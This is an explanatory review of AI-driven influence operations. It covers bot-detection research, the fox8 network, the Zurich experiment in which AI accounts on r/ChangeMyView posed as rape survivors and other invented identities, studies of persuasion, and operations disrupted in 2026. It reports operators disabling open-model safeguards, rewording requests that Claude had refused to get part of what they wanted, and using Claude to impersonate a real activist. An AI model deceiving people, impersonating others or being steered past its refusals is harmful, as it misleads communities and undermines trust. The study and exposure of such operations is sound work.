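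The formula doesn't show why A and B shared the same article. They could be two sockpuppets with one operator, the only two local fans of a little-known singer, or activists whose organisation asked them to repost a petition. Small communities share things that few other people do, and the weighting counts such shares more heavily. Mannocci and colleagues note that protesters, boycott organisers and governments handling emergencies also coordinate online. An investigator therefore needs other evidence of deception, such as stolen profile photographs or invented biographies.

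Another problem with keeping a fixed share of links is that some will survive even if the data contain no campaign. In *Information Operations Exploit APIs to Manipulate Social Media*, Pote, Flammini and Menczer (2026) therefore make 1,000 shuffled copies of the record of who shared what, keeping each account's activity and each item's popularity fixed. They keep a link only if such a strong similarity rarely appears in the shuffled copies. This removes coincidental links but not those between members of a fan club, who share the same things on purpose.

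### The fox8 network

In 2023 a network of Twitter accounts was discovered because it had posted a chatbot's refusals. Yang and Menczer (2023), in *Anatomy of an AI-powered malicious social botnet*, searched Twitter for "as an ai language model", a phrase that OpenAI's ChatGPT often used when declining a request. They found 12,226 tweets from 9,112 accounts over nearly seven months.

The phrase didn't prove that an account was a bot, since people also used it when quoting ChatGPT. But some of the accounts kept linking to the same three suspicious websites. One was fox8.news, which is unrelated to the legitimate news outlet at fox8.com. Yang and Menczer collected every account that linked to any of the three sites, and found 1,140 that appeared to belong to a single network. The operators had apparently posted ChatGPT's output without checking it. The accounts promoted cryptocurrency scams,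 followed one another and amplified one another's posts.

Software for detecting AI-written text could not reliably distinguish the fox8 accounts from real people. Individual accounts could look normal, but they were easy to recognise as a group. Ariyarathne, Ariyarathne and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Change as a Signal for Identifying Social Media Manipulation*, later tested several methods on these accounts and an equal number of human ones. They measured success by F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines precision (the share of flags that are correct) with recall (the share of targets found). Comparing retweets or posting times gave an F1 of 0.99, while comparing hashtags found only 21 percent of the network.

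The search found fox8 only because its operators carelessly let refusals through. It would have missed a network that filtered them out, so fox8 is good evidence that networks like it existed by early 2023 but gives little idea of how common they were.

### New signals in 2026

Language models make it easy to avoid the repetition that many coordination detectors rely on. Antonakaki and Ioannidis (2026) measured this effect in *TeleTwin* by adding invented AI-written campaigns to an archive of messages from up to 195 real channels on Telegram, a messaging service. They knew which channels were fake, and they published nothing on Telegram itself.

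A detector that looked for identical text found copied campaigns perfectly but did no better than chance once the model reworded each message. Detectors based on timing and shared links failed similarly. Software that compared the meaning of messages, even across English and Russian, still separated the campaigns perfectly when each fake channel posted campaign material four times a day.

At one such post a day, the detector still had a high AUC of 0.87 to 0.94, but real channels so outnumbered fake ones that, on average, at most one of the ten channels it ranked most suspicious belonged to the campaign. To catch 80 percent of the channels in the hardest campaign to detect, it had to flag 16.6 percent of the real channels. It flagged nearly 30 percent of the accounts that collect public reports about the war but only 2 percent of the Palestinian and Arab channels. Channels that relay the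 same news agencies look coordinated even when nobody is directing them.

**Patterns of action** may be harder to disguise than wording. In *Beyond Content*, Schneider, Yuan and Rizoiu (2026) analysed 12,064 Reddit users, including 99 accounts linked to the Internet Research Agency. A classifier that used only the sequence of actions, such as starting a thread or replying, reached an F1 of 0.949, compared with 0.912 for one that used the text. After three actions, the scores were 0.914 and 0.742. The agency-linked accounts tended to start several threads at once, while most newcomers began by replying to others. But 18 of the 99 accounts behaved much more like ordinary users, and later operators could learn to do the same.

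Ariyarathne and colleagues measured how much an account's behaviour changes over time. They wrote its actions as a string of symbols, with T for a post, r for a retweet and p for a reply. They then cut the string into segments and calculated how much the segments differed. People's behaviour changed moderately. Some bots repeated themselves almost exactly, while others changed abruptly, perhaps because an operator had given them a new purpose.

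This method uses only 20 features and reached an F1 of 0.86 on a large collection of bots and people, while a newer version of Botometer with more than 1,000 features reached 0.92. On 32 influence operations it averaged 0.88, while methods based on hashtags, retweets and posting times scored between 0.53 and 0.76. However, the classifier was trained on other accounts in the same operation, so investigators would have to identify part of a network before using it this way. The tests also used equal numbers of campaign and ordinary accounts, so precision would be much lower on a real platform.

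**The software that posts for an account** can also reveal an operation. Pote and colleagues examined the names of the apps used to post tweets in 43 operations that Twitter removed between 2018 and 2021. Some names imitated those of Twitter's own apps, and 12 campaigns used what appeared to be one family of rented tools. Adding app use to five other signals modestly raised the median AUC across 26 campaigns, from 0.56 to 0.64. X has since removed the app information, so outsiders can no longer use this signal there.

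The same study found that a real person's account can be made to behave like a bot. After they connected a test account to an online game, the game's app made it follow three cryptocurrency accounts and like four posts without notifying the researchers.

**Combining human and AI judgement** helped less than it might seem. *Human, AI, and Hybrid Ensembles for Detection of Adaptive, RL-based Social Bots* (La Gatta, Subrahmanian and colleagues, 2026) used data from a five-day experiment on a test platform with 80 bots and 225 recruited participants, 86 of whom were active. The bots had learned by trial and error to spread a message while avoiding an automatic detector. Participants reported accounts they suspected, but 38 of the bots received no reports.

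The participants' reports, weighted by how accurate each person had been, had an F1 of 0.582. The best single AI detector reached 0.749 after training on data from the experiment, and a combination of people and several detectors reached 0.761. The human reports mainly reduced false accusations, raising precision to 0.871 from 0.831 for the same kind of combination without people.

One detector in the study, which hadn't been trained on data from the experiment, provides a baseline for these F1 scores. It labelled every account a bot and still scored 0.678, because about half of the accounts in that test were bots.

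Most of this research tests new methods on old operations, except for the experiments on Telegram messages and adaptive bots. The Reddit data end in 2018, and the Twitter data are from before the platform became X.

For *More Sophistication, Less Slop*, Two Six Technologies trained classifiers to find covert pro-Russian and pro-Chinese accounts on X between 2024 and 2026, with an average precision of 86 percent and recall of 83 percent. The accounts it found halved their output over the period and posted more slowly, and more of the pro-Russian ones stopped posting for a long stretch each day, as a person does when asleep. The company found between 5,000 and 11,000 accounts for each country, with no major increase over time. The true number could still have risen if some accounts had become humanlike enough to escape the classifiers.

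### The Yandex data centres

In October 2026 many people on X thought they had found a much simpler test for Russian bots. Between October 7 and 11, Ukrainian drones struck three data centres belonging to Yandex, a Russian search and technology company. Posts on X soon claimed that the strikes had silenced Russian-run accounts among supporters of Donald Trump, Germany's far-right AfD party and the British party Reform UK. Six of the most widely shared posts received 6.3 million views in total.

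The most frequently cited chart showed automated traffic from Yandex's network falling to 0.4 percent of its recent peak. Graphika's *Yandex Strikes, Russian Bots and Influence Operations* explains that this traffic comes mostly from the crawler that indexes web pages for Yandex's search engine. It has nothing to do with social media accounts. Gorwa and Guilbeault had warned of the same confusion in 2018.

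Graphika, which maps online communities, checked whether the accounts had gone quiet. On Sunday, October 11, 1,022 accounts in its AfD-related communities published 40,365 posts, 4 percent fewer than the 42,040 that 1,037 accounts had published a week earlier. That drop was well within the normal range, since the Sunday total had changed by as much as 38 percent from one week to the next during the previous 11 weeks. A Czech member of the European Parliament had shared a chart showing a 56 percent fall, but the chart gave neither a platform nor a source. The French newspaper *Le Parisien* repeated his claim.

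The posts had offered the supposed silence as proof that much of these movements' online support was Russian, but the numbers stayed steady. The clearest declines that Graphika found were in Russian-speaking communities. The steady numbers don't prove that every account belonged to a real German voter, because a Russian operation could run without Yandex's data centres.

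## AI personas on Reddit and the evidence that they persuade

Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich ran 34 AI accounts on Reddit, a site of user-run discussion forums, to measure how persuasive such accounts are on a real platform. The accounts argued with people who didn't know that AI was writing the replies. They seemed to persuade far more often than ordinary users did, but the experiment had serious flaws and the researchers decided not to publish it. Controlled experiments give stronger evidence that AI can change opinions, though mostly among paid participants.

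### The experiment on r/ChangeMyView

The researchers chose r/ChangeMyView, a forum with almost 4 million users, where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Every direct reply must challenge some part of the opinion. If a reply makes the original poster reconsider, the poster awards it a "delta" (∆), the mathematical symbol for change.

The researchers, who remain anonymous, described their method in *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), a summary they wrote while the experiment was still running. Their software picked posts that a language model could answer without knowing about events after 2023, and randomly assigned each post to one of three conditions. Language models drafted 16 replies to each post, and another model chose the best in a knockout tournament. After at least ten minutes, one of the accounts posted the winner. The researchers say one of them checked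 every comment for harmful content.

| Condition | What the AI had to work with | Comments that earned a delta | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personalised | The post and a guess at the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics | 18.0% | 13–25% |
| Generic | The post only | 16.8% | 12–23% |
| Community-aligned | The post, with a model trained on comments that had earned deltas | 9.0% | 5–14% |
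| Human baseline | Direct replies by ordinary users | 2.7% | 2–3% |

For the personalised condition, a separate model guessed the poster's characteristics from their last 100 posts and comments. 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* reported that the model's instructions falsely stated that the users had given informed consent. The personalised and generic rates are almost the same, so the guesses made little difference.

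404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* put the experiment's total at more than 1,700 comments, while the archive that Reddit later let the forum's moderators release contains 1,532. The reported rates are based on only 478 posts. The accounts had commented on 1,061 posts by the time of the summary, but the researchers discarded those that people had since deleted. If the three groups were about equal in size, the AI comments earned roughly 70 deltas in total.

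### Problems with the comparison

The experiment had no proper control group. The researchers randomly assigned posts to the three AI conditions, but not to AI or human commenters. The human baseline included every direct reply, however hasty, while each AI comment was the best of 16 drafts. A fairer test would have given some posts to people with the time and motivation to write a careful answer.

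The researchers adjusted for how quickly replies appeared. They also compared the AI with individual users who had written at least 30 comments in the previous year, and the persuasion rate of the personalised AI replies ranked in the 99th percentile. But those users chose which posts to answer, so the ranking doesn't show how they would have done on the posts the AI answered.

Discarding deleted posts removed 55 percent of the sample. People who delete a post may be less open to persuasion than those who leave it up, which would inflate the AI's rates. However, this alone probably doesn't explain the result. Even if none of the deleted posts had produced a delta, the AI's rate would be about 6.6 percent (about 70 deltas from 1,061 posts), still more than twice the human baseline.

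A delta is also an imprecise measure of persuasion. A poster can award one for a small concession, and nobody measured the posters' opinions before and after or asked again a month later. In one exchange the researchers reproduce, a poster gives a delta for help in "considering factors that I previously ignored", which isn't the same as changing sides. Unlike most people reading about politics online, users of r/ChangeMyView have asked for counterarguments and belong to a community that rewards people for conceding a point.

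Some of the posters that the researchers' accounts argued with may also have been bots. Members of the forum asked how the researchers could know they weren't, and the summary describes no check for this. The researchers reported that no user had raised concerns that AI was writing the accounts' comments. But Reddit told Research Live, for *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study*, that it had identified most of the accounts before the researchers disclosed the experiment. Pursuit's *We can’t tell if we’re being persuaded by a person* reports that Reddit removed 21 of the 34 accounts.

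### Invented identities

One account claimed to be a male survivor of statutory rape. Another wrote "as a Black man" to criticise the Black Lives Matter movement, and a third claimed to work at a domestic violence shelter. In *How Far Did They Go?*, Jaidka and Ahmed (2026) examined all 1,532 comments in the released archive and found that in 43 percent the account claimed an identity or personal experience. About 65 percent of comments appealed to first-hand experience and 75 percent to outside sources such as laws or research. Only 4 percent claimed formal credentials.

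Jaidka and Ahmed used a language model to label the comments and checked samples of the labels by hand. They compared the results with earlier studies of the forum, in which most human counterarguments made no claim to authority. The comparison is approximate because the human comments came from other threads, but differences in topic are unlikely to explain a gap that large.

The false identities make the main result harder to interpret. A reader who changes their mind after hearing from a supposed survivor has responded to made-up evidence, so some of the AI's advantage over people may have come from its false claims about who it was. The experiment can't show how much, because its three conditions didn't separate comments that used an invented identity from those that didn't.

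### The complaint and the responses

The researchers told the forum's moderators about the experiment in March 2025, after it had ended, and the moderators told users on April 26. The accounts had broken the forum's rule against AI-generated comments. The moderators filed a complaint with the university and asked it to block publication. In *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (Retraction Watch, 2025), the moderators said that they gladly help researchers who ask first, but that this team had manipulated members instead of observing them. Casey Fiesler, an information scientist at the University of Colorado, called the experiment "one of the worst violations of research ethics I've ever seen".

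The researchers apologised for breaking the rules but argued that disclosing the AI would have made the study impossible and that the subject was important enough to justify secrecy. This is a reasonable argument for not warning each poster in advance, but it doesn't explain why they didn't tell the moderators or Reddit. OpenAI had tested its models' persuasiveness on a downloaded copy of the forum's discussions without deceiving anyone, so a less intrusive option was available.

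The university at first defended the work, telling the moderators that the risks were minimal and the insights important. It had given the principal investigator a formal warning, but it considered blocking publication disproportionate and outside its powers. Reddit banned the accounts, and its chief legal officer, Ben Lee, called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level" and announced formal legal demands. The researchers then decided not to publish and promised to stop using the data.

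According to the summary, the university's ethics committee had approved the study. But the university told 404 Media that the committee had called the study "exceptionally challenging" and advised the team to justify its approach better, inform participants as much as possible and follow the platform's rules. This advice wasn't binding. The committee has since said it will review such studies more strictly and coordinate with online communities beforehand.

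### AI-written propaganda articles

Better-controlled research on AI propaganda began with whole articles. *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?* (Goldstein, Chao and colleagues, 2024) reports a December 2021 survey of 8,221 Americans. The researchers took six articles from covert campaigns that investigators had traced to Iran or Russia, and had GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, write new articles making the same points. Each person read articles on two of the topics and rated the main claims of the other four without reading anything about them.

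Of people who hadn't read an article, 24.4 percent agreed with its claim, compared with 43.5 percent of those who read GPT-3's version and 47.4 percent of those who read the original. The small gap between the two versions disappeared when a person discarded the two of GPT-3's 18 articles that didn't argue the claim. When a person also improved GPT-3's instructions and picked the best article on each topic, agreement reached 52.7 percent.

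These effects are large partly because many of the claims were obscure, such as one that Saudi Arabia had promised to help pay for a wall on the US–Mexico border. People rated each claim right after reading an article arguing for it. The experiment shows that even a model from 2020 could nearly match working propagandists, but it doesn't show how long the effect lasted.

*Generative propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, 2025) describes a real operation that switched to AI. DC Weekly, a website with ties to Russia, posed as an American news outlet with invented journalists. Until September 2023 it copied articles almost word for word, mainly from the right-wing site Gateway Pundit and the Russian state broadcaster RT. It then used an OpenAI model to rewrite articles from Fox News and Russian state media. The operators left some of the model's notes in the published text, including a note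 that the article's tone favoured Republicans.

Daily output rose to 2.4 times its earlier level. Output had fallen in the two months before the switch, so the researchers used the busier period before that decline as their baseline to avoid exaggerating the increase. They couldn't rule out that other changes at the site, such as more staff or money, contributed to the rise.

To test whether quality had suffered as DC Weekly more than doubled its output, researchers showed 880 Americans its articles about the war in Ukraine from before and after the switch. Both sets increased agreement with the articles' main points. The older articles were slightly more persuasive, but the difference wasn't statistically significant, and readers found the site equally credible in both periods.

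The researchers measured what the site published and how survey participants reacted, not how many people read it. Most of its articles probably served to make it look like a genuine news outlet, so that it could plant false stories among them. One such story, that Ukrainian President Volodymyr Zelenskyy had bought luxury yachts, spread to tens of thousands of social media users, including members of Congress. AI may be more useful to an operation like this for producing convincing filler than for writing the stories that spread.

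### Persuasion in conversation

A persona that replies to people may be more persuasive than an article. The largest test is *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025), in which 76,977 British adults discussed a political issue with one of 19 language models. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, and a control group had no persuasive conversation.

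The models moved opinion by an average of 9.4 points on the scale, which does not mean that 9.4 percent of people changed sides. Conversations with OpenAI's GPT-4o were 41 percent more persuasive than a 200-word message by the same model, which implies that the message moved opinion by about 7 points. A month later, between 36 and 42 percent of the conversations' effect remained.

The models persuaded mainly by supplying information. Instructing a model to focus on facts and evidence worked better than instructing it to tell stories or appeal to the other person's moral values. But the most persuasive methods tended to make the models less accurate. When the researchers told a newer version of GPT-4o to use information, 62 percent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 percent under other instructions.

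Tailoring arguments to the individual added only 0.43 points on average. The personalised and generic conditions on Reddit also performed almost equally, though that evidence is much weaker. Operators may gain little from profiling each target.

Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, published in *Nature*, tested persuasion about a ballot measure and about election candidates in the United States, Canada and Poland. Here too the models relied on facts and evidence, not sophisticated psychological techniques. Models arguing for right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims in all three countries. Petrova (2025), in *AI can change political opinions by flooding voters*, reports that chatbots in the two journals' studies often changed opinions more than television advertisements do.

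The Zurich researchers had no properly matched human persuaders to compare with their AI. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) made that comparison in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. They randomly assigned participants to text conversations with either an AI or a person, and offered the best human persuaders prizes of up to £1,000. The table shows how far each group of human persuaders moved opinion and how much further the AI moved it.

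| Human persuaders | Effect, in points | AI's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters had helped choose the issues and had been paid to research them. The AI still beat them after coaching in which they practised against it and saw what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. In a separate test, the AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations for Save the Children, so its advantage wasn't limited to survey answers.

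The AI's lead depended on the length and speed of its replies. The debaters averaged 54 words a reply and took about 95 seconds, while the AI wrote 294 words almost instantly. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters fell to zero. A covert persona in a live chat faces a similar limit, because long, instant replies would look suspicious. But even with these limits, the AI matched champion debaters, who were about twice as persuasive as ordinary people, and one operator can run many such conversations at once.

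### Paid participants and people scrolling a feed

The participants in these studies had agreed to discuss politics, and the researchers paid them for it. In the 2025 study, they could leave after two exchanges without losing their fee, but conversations averaged seven exchanges and nine minutes, so they evidently found the discussions engaging. However, they had already set aside time for a survey and had no other posts to distract them.

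Hackenburg and colleagues think attention is perhaps the most important limit on AI persuasion outside a survey. Long conversations full of information are the most persuasive, but it is also hardest to get people to have them.

Suppose an operation gets a persuasive message into 100,000 people's feeds, and 5,000 of them read it carefully. If it moves those readers by 7 points, as the short messages did in the 2025 study, the average effect across all 100,000 is 0.35 points. If 40 percent of that lasts a month, as with the conversations, the average falls to 0.14 points. Other posts arguing the opposite could reduce it further. The experiments measured the 7-point effect, but the share of people who read the message is invented and would vary enormously between a popular thread and an account with no followers.

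Differences in attention help explain why experiments find large effects while research on Russian posts on Twitter in 2016, which people might have scrolled past, found no detectable effect. An operation using AI personas could get closer to the experimental results by finding people who want to argue, as the Zurich researchers did. People who posted their opinions on r/ChangeMyView had a reason to read each reply closely. Other readers of the thread lacked that reason, and the deltas don't show what they thought.

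### Evidence on perceived consensus

Schroeder and colleagues forecast that swarms of AI agents will fabricate consensus, making an opinion look more popular than it is. Persuasion experiments provide little evidence about this, because they nearly always test one article or conversation at a time.

In *The persuasive potential of AI-paraphrased information at scale*, Dash, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested whether AI paraphrasing makes a campaign's messages more persuasive. They took tweets from two false campaigns, one claiming fraud in the 2020 US election and the other claiming that an elite had used the coronavirus pandemic for profit and power. In both, many accounts had posted identical text. The researchers used ChatGPT to reword these messages so that they looked independent. They then showed 1,200 Americans sets of ten posts, seven of which repeated the campaign's message word for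 word or in varied wording. A control group saw other posts.

People who saw the reworded posts estimated slightly more public support for the false claims than the control group did, by 1.7 points (95 percent interval 0.2 to 3.2). For the identical posts, the increase was 1.2 points and not statistically significant. The experiment is modest evidence that repetition affects perceived support, but it doesn't establish that AI rewording works better than copying, because the difference between the two kinds of post wasn't significant either.

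Neither kind of post significantly increased belief in the false claims across all participants. The reworded posts increased belief more among Republicans than among Democrats for the exact claims they had seen, but the researchers hadn't planned this comparison and the result was only just significant. Most participants had probably made up their minds about both subjects years earlier, and repetition is most effective with claims people are unsure about. Seeing ten posts in one sitting is also much weaker exposure than seeing the same opinion every day for months.

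*A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (2026) tested whether people conform to a group's answers on moral decisions. It randomly assigned 165 people to a control group or to one of three groups designed to compare AI and human influence. With about 41 people in each group, the experiment could easily miss small effects. Donati and Song's field experiment offers better evidence that apparent public opinion matters, since a couple of critical comments changed how people reacted to an organisation's posts. However, readers may have responded to the comments' arguments rather than to the number of people who seemed to agree.

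Evidence on false consensus is scarce partly because it is harder to collect. Researchers can test a persuasive message by randomly assigning it to individuals. To test a false majority, they must randomly assign whole communities, because members see the same accounts and react to one another. An experiment on twenty forums with 5,000 members each would include 100,000 people but give only 20 independent observations, and ten of those forums would have to be free of the personas for comparison.

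Researchers also need to ask separately what people believe and what they think others believe. Dash and colleagues' results suggest that a campaign could change people's sense of what others believe without changing their own beliefs. This might still affect behaviour, for example by persuading people who disagree to keep quiet. To detect that effect, researchers would need records of what people chose not to post, or interviews with them afterwards.

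Consent is the other obstacle. An individual can agree to a survey that involves some deception and learn the truth at the end, but one member can't consent for a whole forum. Jaidka and Ahmed argue that research ethics focuses on individuals and needs rules for harm to communities. After the Zurich experiment, moderators have good reason to refuse permission for similar studies. A private test platform avoids this problem because everyone on it can agree to take part without knowing which accounts are fake. La Gatta and colleagues ran one for five days to study whether people could spot bots. Researchers could test false consensus by keeping volunteers on such a platform for several months, with AI personas forming a majority in some groups and absent from others, though this would be expensive.

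## AI-run campaigns and front organisations in 2026

Researchers have little evidence on whether AI personas can fake a majority in a real community, but Schroeder and colleagues expect operators to try. During 2026, journalists and AI companies described several operations that automated much of this work. Most of the operations that relied on fake accounts had few real readers. OpenAI rated a Russian front organisation highest on the Breakout Scale. Its employees in Latin America did most of its research themselves and apparently didn't know whom they were working for.

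### The swarm forecast

In the version of their argument that *Science* published in January 2026, Schroeder and colleagues define a malicious AI swarm as a set of AI agents that:

1. keep lasting identities and memories;
2. pursue shared goals while varying their tone and content;
3. adapt in real time to engagement, to signals from the platform and to people's responses;
4. operate with minimal human oversight; and
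5. can work across several platforms.

Simple scripts have long been able to post on several platforms without supervision. According to the researchers, combining that scale with variety and quick adaptation is new.

To fabricate consensus, a swarm could first map online communities and their beliefs. Its personas would then join several communities, including ones that normally disagree, and make the same claim in each group's own language. Someone who sees conservatives, progressives and a local parents' group all agree may conclude that each reached the view independently. Real members may then repeat the claim, which would make the apparent agreement partly genuine.

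The researchers contrast this with the Internet Research Agency's work in 2016, which was limited by what its employees could write and revise in a shift. They stress that the harms depend largely on how platforms rank posts and how people respond. People may protect themselves by moving to smaller communities or relying more on professional journalism.

They also expect swarms to improve by testing many versions of a message and spreading the one that works best. This requires an audience, however many versions a swarm writes. If one wording gets replies from 1 percent of viewers and another from 1.2 percent, an operator would need about 43,000 views of each to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual threshold for statistical significance.

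### Agents working for Iran, China and Israeli firms

On September 18, 2026, the *New York Times* reported the closest known match to the forecast. Frenkel, Tan and Volz (2026), in *Iran and China Create First-of-Their-Kind Autonomous A.I. Influence Campaigns*, relied on security researchers and on US officials who weren't authorised to speak publicly. According to these sources, the operators built hundreds of agents using open Chinese models, which anyone can download and modify, and in most cases switched off the safeguards that would normally make the models refuse such work. The agents opened accounts on Instagram, Facebook, X and TikTok, posted about politics and coordinated their messages. Investigators concluded that governments backed the Chinese and Iranian campaigns and traced two others to private companies in Israel.

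The Iranian accounts posed as ordinary Americans living in major cities. They spread memes and criticism of the Republican Party, and tagged journalists and politicians in their comments. The accounts were active in the first half of the year and had nearly 80,000 followers. That is modest for a whole network, since the Internet Research Agency's "Jenna Abrams" account alone had 70,000. Followers may also be fake, or may never see a given post.

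Two people with knowledge of one of the Israeli campaigns attributed it to IntelEye, a Tel Aviv firm founded in 2023 by former members of the spyware company NSO Group. A US security official told Frenkel and colleagues that its agents had created thousands of accounts on the same four platforms. The accounts replied to posts about Israel's national election, scheduled for October. Some of their own posts supported Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu and others opposed him, so it is unclear from the content whom the campaign was meant to help.

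Meta had described the same development in its August threat report, which mentioned Iranian and Israeli campaigns without giving details. The company said that AI was now part of automated systems that could "produce, adapt, and distribute content with minimal human intervention".

These campaigns clearly had three of the five properties: they coordinated their messages, needed little supervision and worked on several platforms. It is less clear how much the personas remembered or whether they changed their approach when people replied. People who knew of the campaigns called them crude. There is no public measure of whether the accounts made any opinion look more popular than it was.

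Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes an operation that Anthropic linked to the People's Mojahedin Organization of Iran, an exiled opposition group. Its operators shared an AI agent that kept long-term instructions in files. They had Claude, Anthropic's model, read about 8,400 Telegram posts by a real activist and then impersonate him in live conversations with his contacts. The operation also had a human committee that approved material.

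A person working alone in Bangladesh used software that had Claude write false news in fixed batches. Another program queued the finished videos for YouTube up to months in advance. This needed very little supervision, but videos scheduled that far ahead can't reflect anyone's response.

### LKM Company and the Malaysian platform

Private companies ran two of the largest networks that Anthropic found. Anthropic traced one to LKM Company, a French digital advertising agency. That network included about 70 websites that posed as local newsrooms, each with its own X account, and more than 250 other X accounts that commented on their articles. The operators used Claude to write new articles and to give real journalists' work a political slant. They published both under invented reporters' names.

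The sites published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages, aimed at readers on six continents. They had no consistent ideology, and the operators sometimes had one story rewritten with opposite slants for different audiences. Within three minutes on September 11, 2025, several sites published almost identical articles about the conflict between Rwanda and the Democratic Republic of Congo. Anthropic suspects that one or more clients had a stake in that conflict, but it couldn't identify them and found no evidence that a government directed the work.

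Anthropic rated the network Category Two because most of the articles drew little visible response. The company says it stopped the operation before the network could build a genuine audience. But the sites dated from mid-2025, and Anthropic's report covers only operations it disrupted from December onwards, so the network had at least four months to find readers.

The other network belonged to an election-manipulation platform aimed mainly at Malaysia. Anthropic linked the platform to BBS Bilisim Teknolojileri, an Istanbul technology company that sold access to it. The platform was presented as a tool against disinformation, but in their own documents the operators advertised it as a "military-grade" system for political operations.

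The operators used Claude to build software that combined census data with millions of voter records. The software profiled all 222 of Malaysia's parliamentary constituencies, especially their divisions over race, religion and royalty. It also managed about 1,000 fake X accounts and a news site called Malaysia Pulse, which republished Russian and Chinese state media as if it were independent Malaysian reporting.

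The operators also used Claude to write intelligence dossiers with invented allegations against an opposition politician and civil-society groups. Claude refused some requests, and the operators reworded them to get part of what they wanted. Anthropic rated this operation Category Two as well, because it found no sign that the material had reached genuine communities.

### Dark Clark

OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published on October 8, 2026, describes an operation that the company named "Dark Clark" after Mia Clark, the invented head of a supposed Latin American think tank called the Social Research Center. The center presented itself as a research platform on the Indian diaspora in Latin America and the region's relations with India (Antoniuk, 2026, *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*). The Russians who apparently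 controlled it mainly wanted to damage Ukraine's reputation in Latin America and, to a lesser extent, to influence politics in countries such as Argentina and Bolivia.

They recruited local people to interview experts and write reports. OpenAI believes these employees worked in good faith and produced most of the center's original material. The Internet Research Agency had used a similar method in 2020, when it ran a false news outlet.

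ChatGPT played a surprisingly small part in the operations. The operators used it mainly to write reports to an unknown superior, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). Darren Linvill, who had searched Clemson's data for the Chinese data-centre accounts, said in NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) that trying to save work this way "helped get them caught".

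The operators also made fake recordings. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks to influence Western media*, describes one that they released during anti-government protests in Bolivia in May. In it, a supposed employee of the state water company claimed that the government was about to declare a state of emergency and shut off water to La Paz. The Bolivian government denied this. In another, Ukraine's consul in Ecuador appeared to insult Ecuadorians.

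In the incident that spread furthest, the operators claimed to have emailed schools in May while posing as an education authority in Lima, Peru, and told them to hold events about Ukraine that mentioned Stepan Bandera. Some Ukrainian nationalists admire Bandera, who led an independence movement before and during the Second World War. Many Poles revile him because his movement sided with the Nazis and killed Poles and Jews. A Peruvian news outlet reported that one school held such an event. After a Polish outlet covered it, a far-right Polish member of the European Parliament suggested banning people who professed support for Bandera from entering the country.

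OpenAI rated Dark Clark Category Five, the highest rating it has given to an operation it disrupted. On Nimmo's scale, this category is for material that politicians or celebrities amplify. If the email prompted the school event, the operation changed what some people did, but by impersonating an authority rather than by persuading anyone. The Polish politician's reaction shows that the story reached Europe, but it is much weaker evidence that the operation achieved its main aim of making Latin Americans think worse of Ukraine.

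### The Iranian bylines

OpenAI described an Iranian operation, "Bogus Bylines", in the same report. Its operators invented seven journalists and used ChatGPT to write pitches to editors and polish long English articles about the conflict between the United States and Iran. OpenAI found almost 100 articles under these names, published between July 2025 and October 2026 in about a dozen small and medium-sized outlets. It thought the operators were probably a commercial company working for a client.

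NBC News counted at least 21 articles by four of the invented journalists in the Middle East Monitor, a British publication, according to NPR. Another persona posted in the community section of Daily Kos, a progressive American site. Staff don't review posts there before publication, so not every placement means that the operators deceived an editor.

The same operators produced batches of English and Persian social media comments, which received few likes, views or replies. OpenAI rated the articles Category Four and the comments Category Two. This comparison is more useful than most because the same people ran both efforts and the subjects overlapped.

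### Why real outlets carry material further

OpenAI has exposed 30 covert influence operations in two and a half years. It concludes that operations that place material in real news outlets tend to reach more people than those that rely on fake accounts. Anthropic similarly found that operations reached the most real people when state media distributed their material. In the Central African Republic, for example, a Russian-speaking operator used Claude to help produce daily content for Radio Lengo Songo, a station that the Russian mercenary company Wagner had reportedly created.

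The table shows how the companies rated some of the operations they described in 2026. The Kenyan operation praised a government minister in batches of 50 tweets.

| Operation | Main route to an audience | Breakout category |
|---|---|---|
| Kenyan tweets | Fake accounts and local influencers | One |
| LKM Company | Its own news sites and X accounts | Two |
| Malaysian platform | Fake X accounts and its own news site | Two |
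| Bogus Bylines, comments | Fake commenters | Two |
| Central African Republic | A radio station and local news outlets | Four |
| Bogus Bylines, articles | Independent online outlets | Four |
| Dark Clark | A front organisation, forgeries and news coverage | Five |

An established outlet already has readers, unlike a new account. One outlet that published the Iranian articles had nearly 2 million Facebook followers. Publication also suggests that an editor has checked an article, and other sites may republish it. A platform can suspend a fake account and remove its posts, but it can't delete an article from someone else's website.

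Unwitting employees offer some of the same advantages. They have real names and careers, so an expert who looks them up before agreeing to an interview will find nothing wrong. Bot-detection software won't flag them either, because they are people behaving normally.

Even an elaborate front organisation can attract little attention. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) covers accounts that promoted the International Burke Institute, a self-described "expert community" based in Israel. The institute tried hard to look respectable and named UNICEF as a partner, which UNICEF denied. Most of its posts received few views, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The influence operation that ran on borrowed reputations*, and OpenAI rated the operation at the low end of Category Three.

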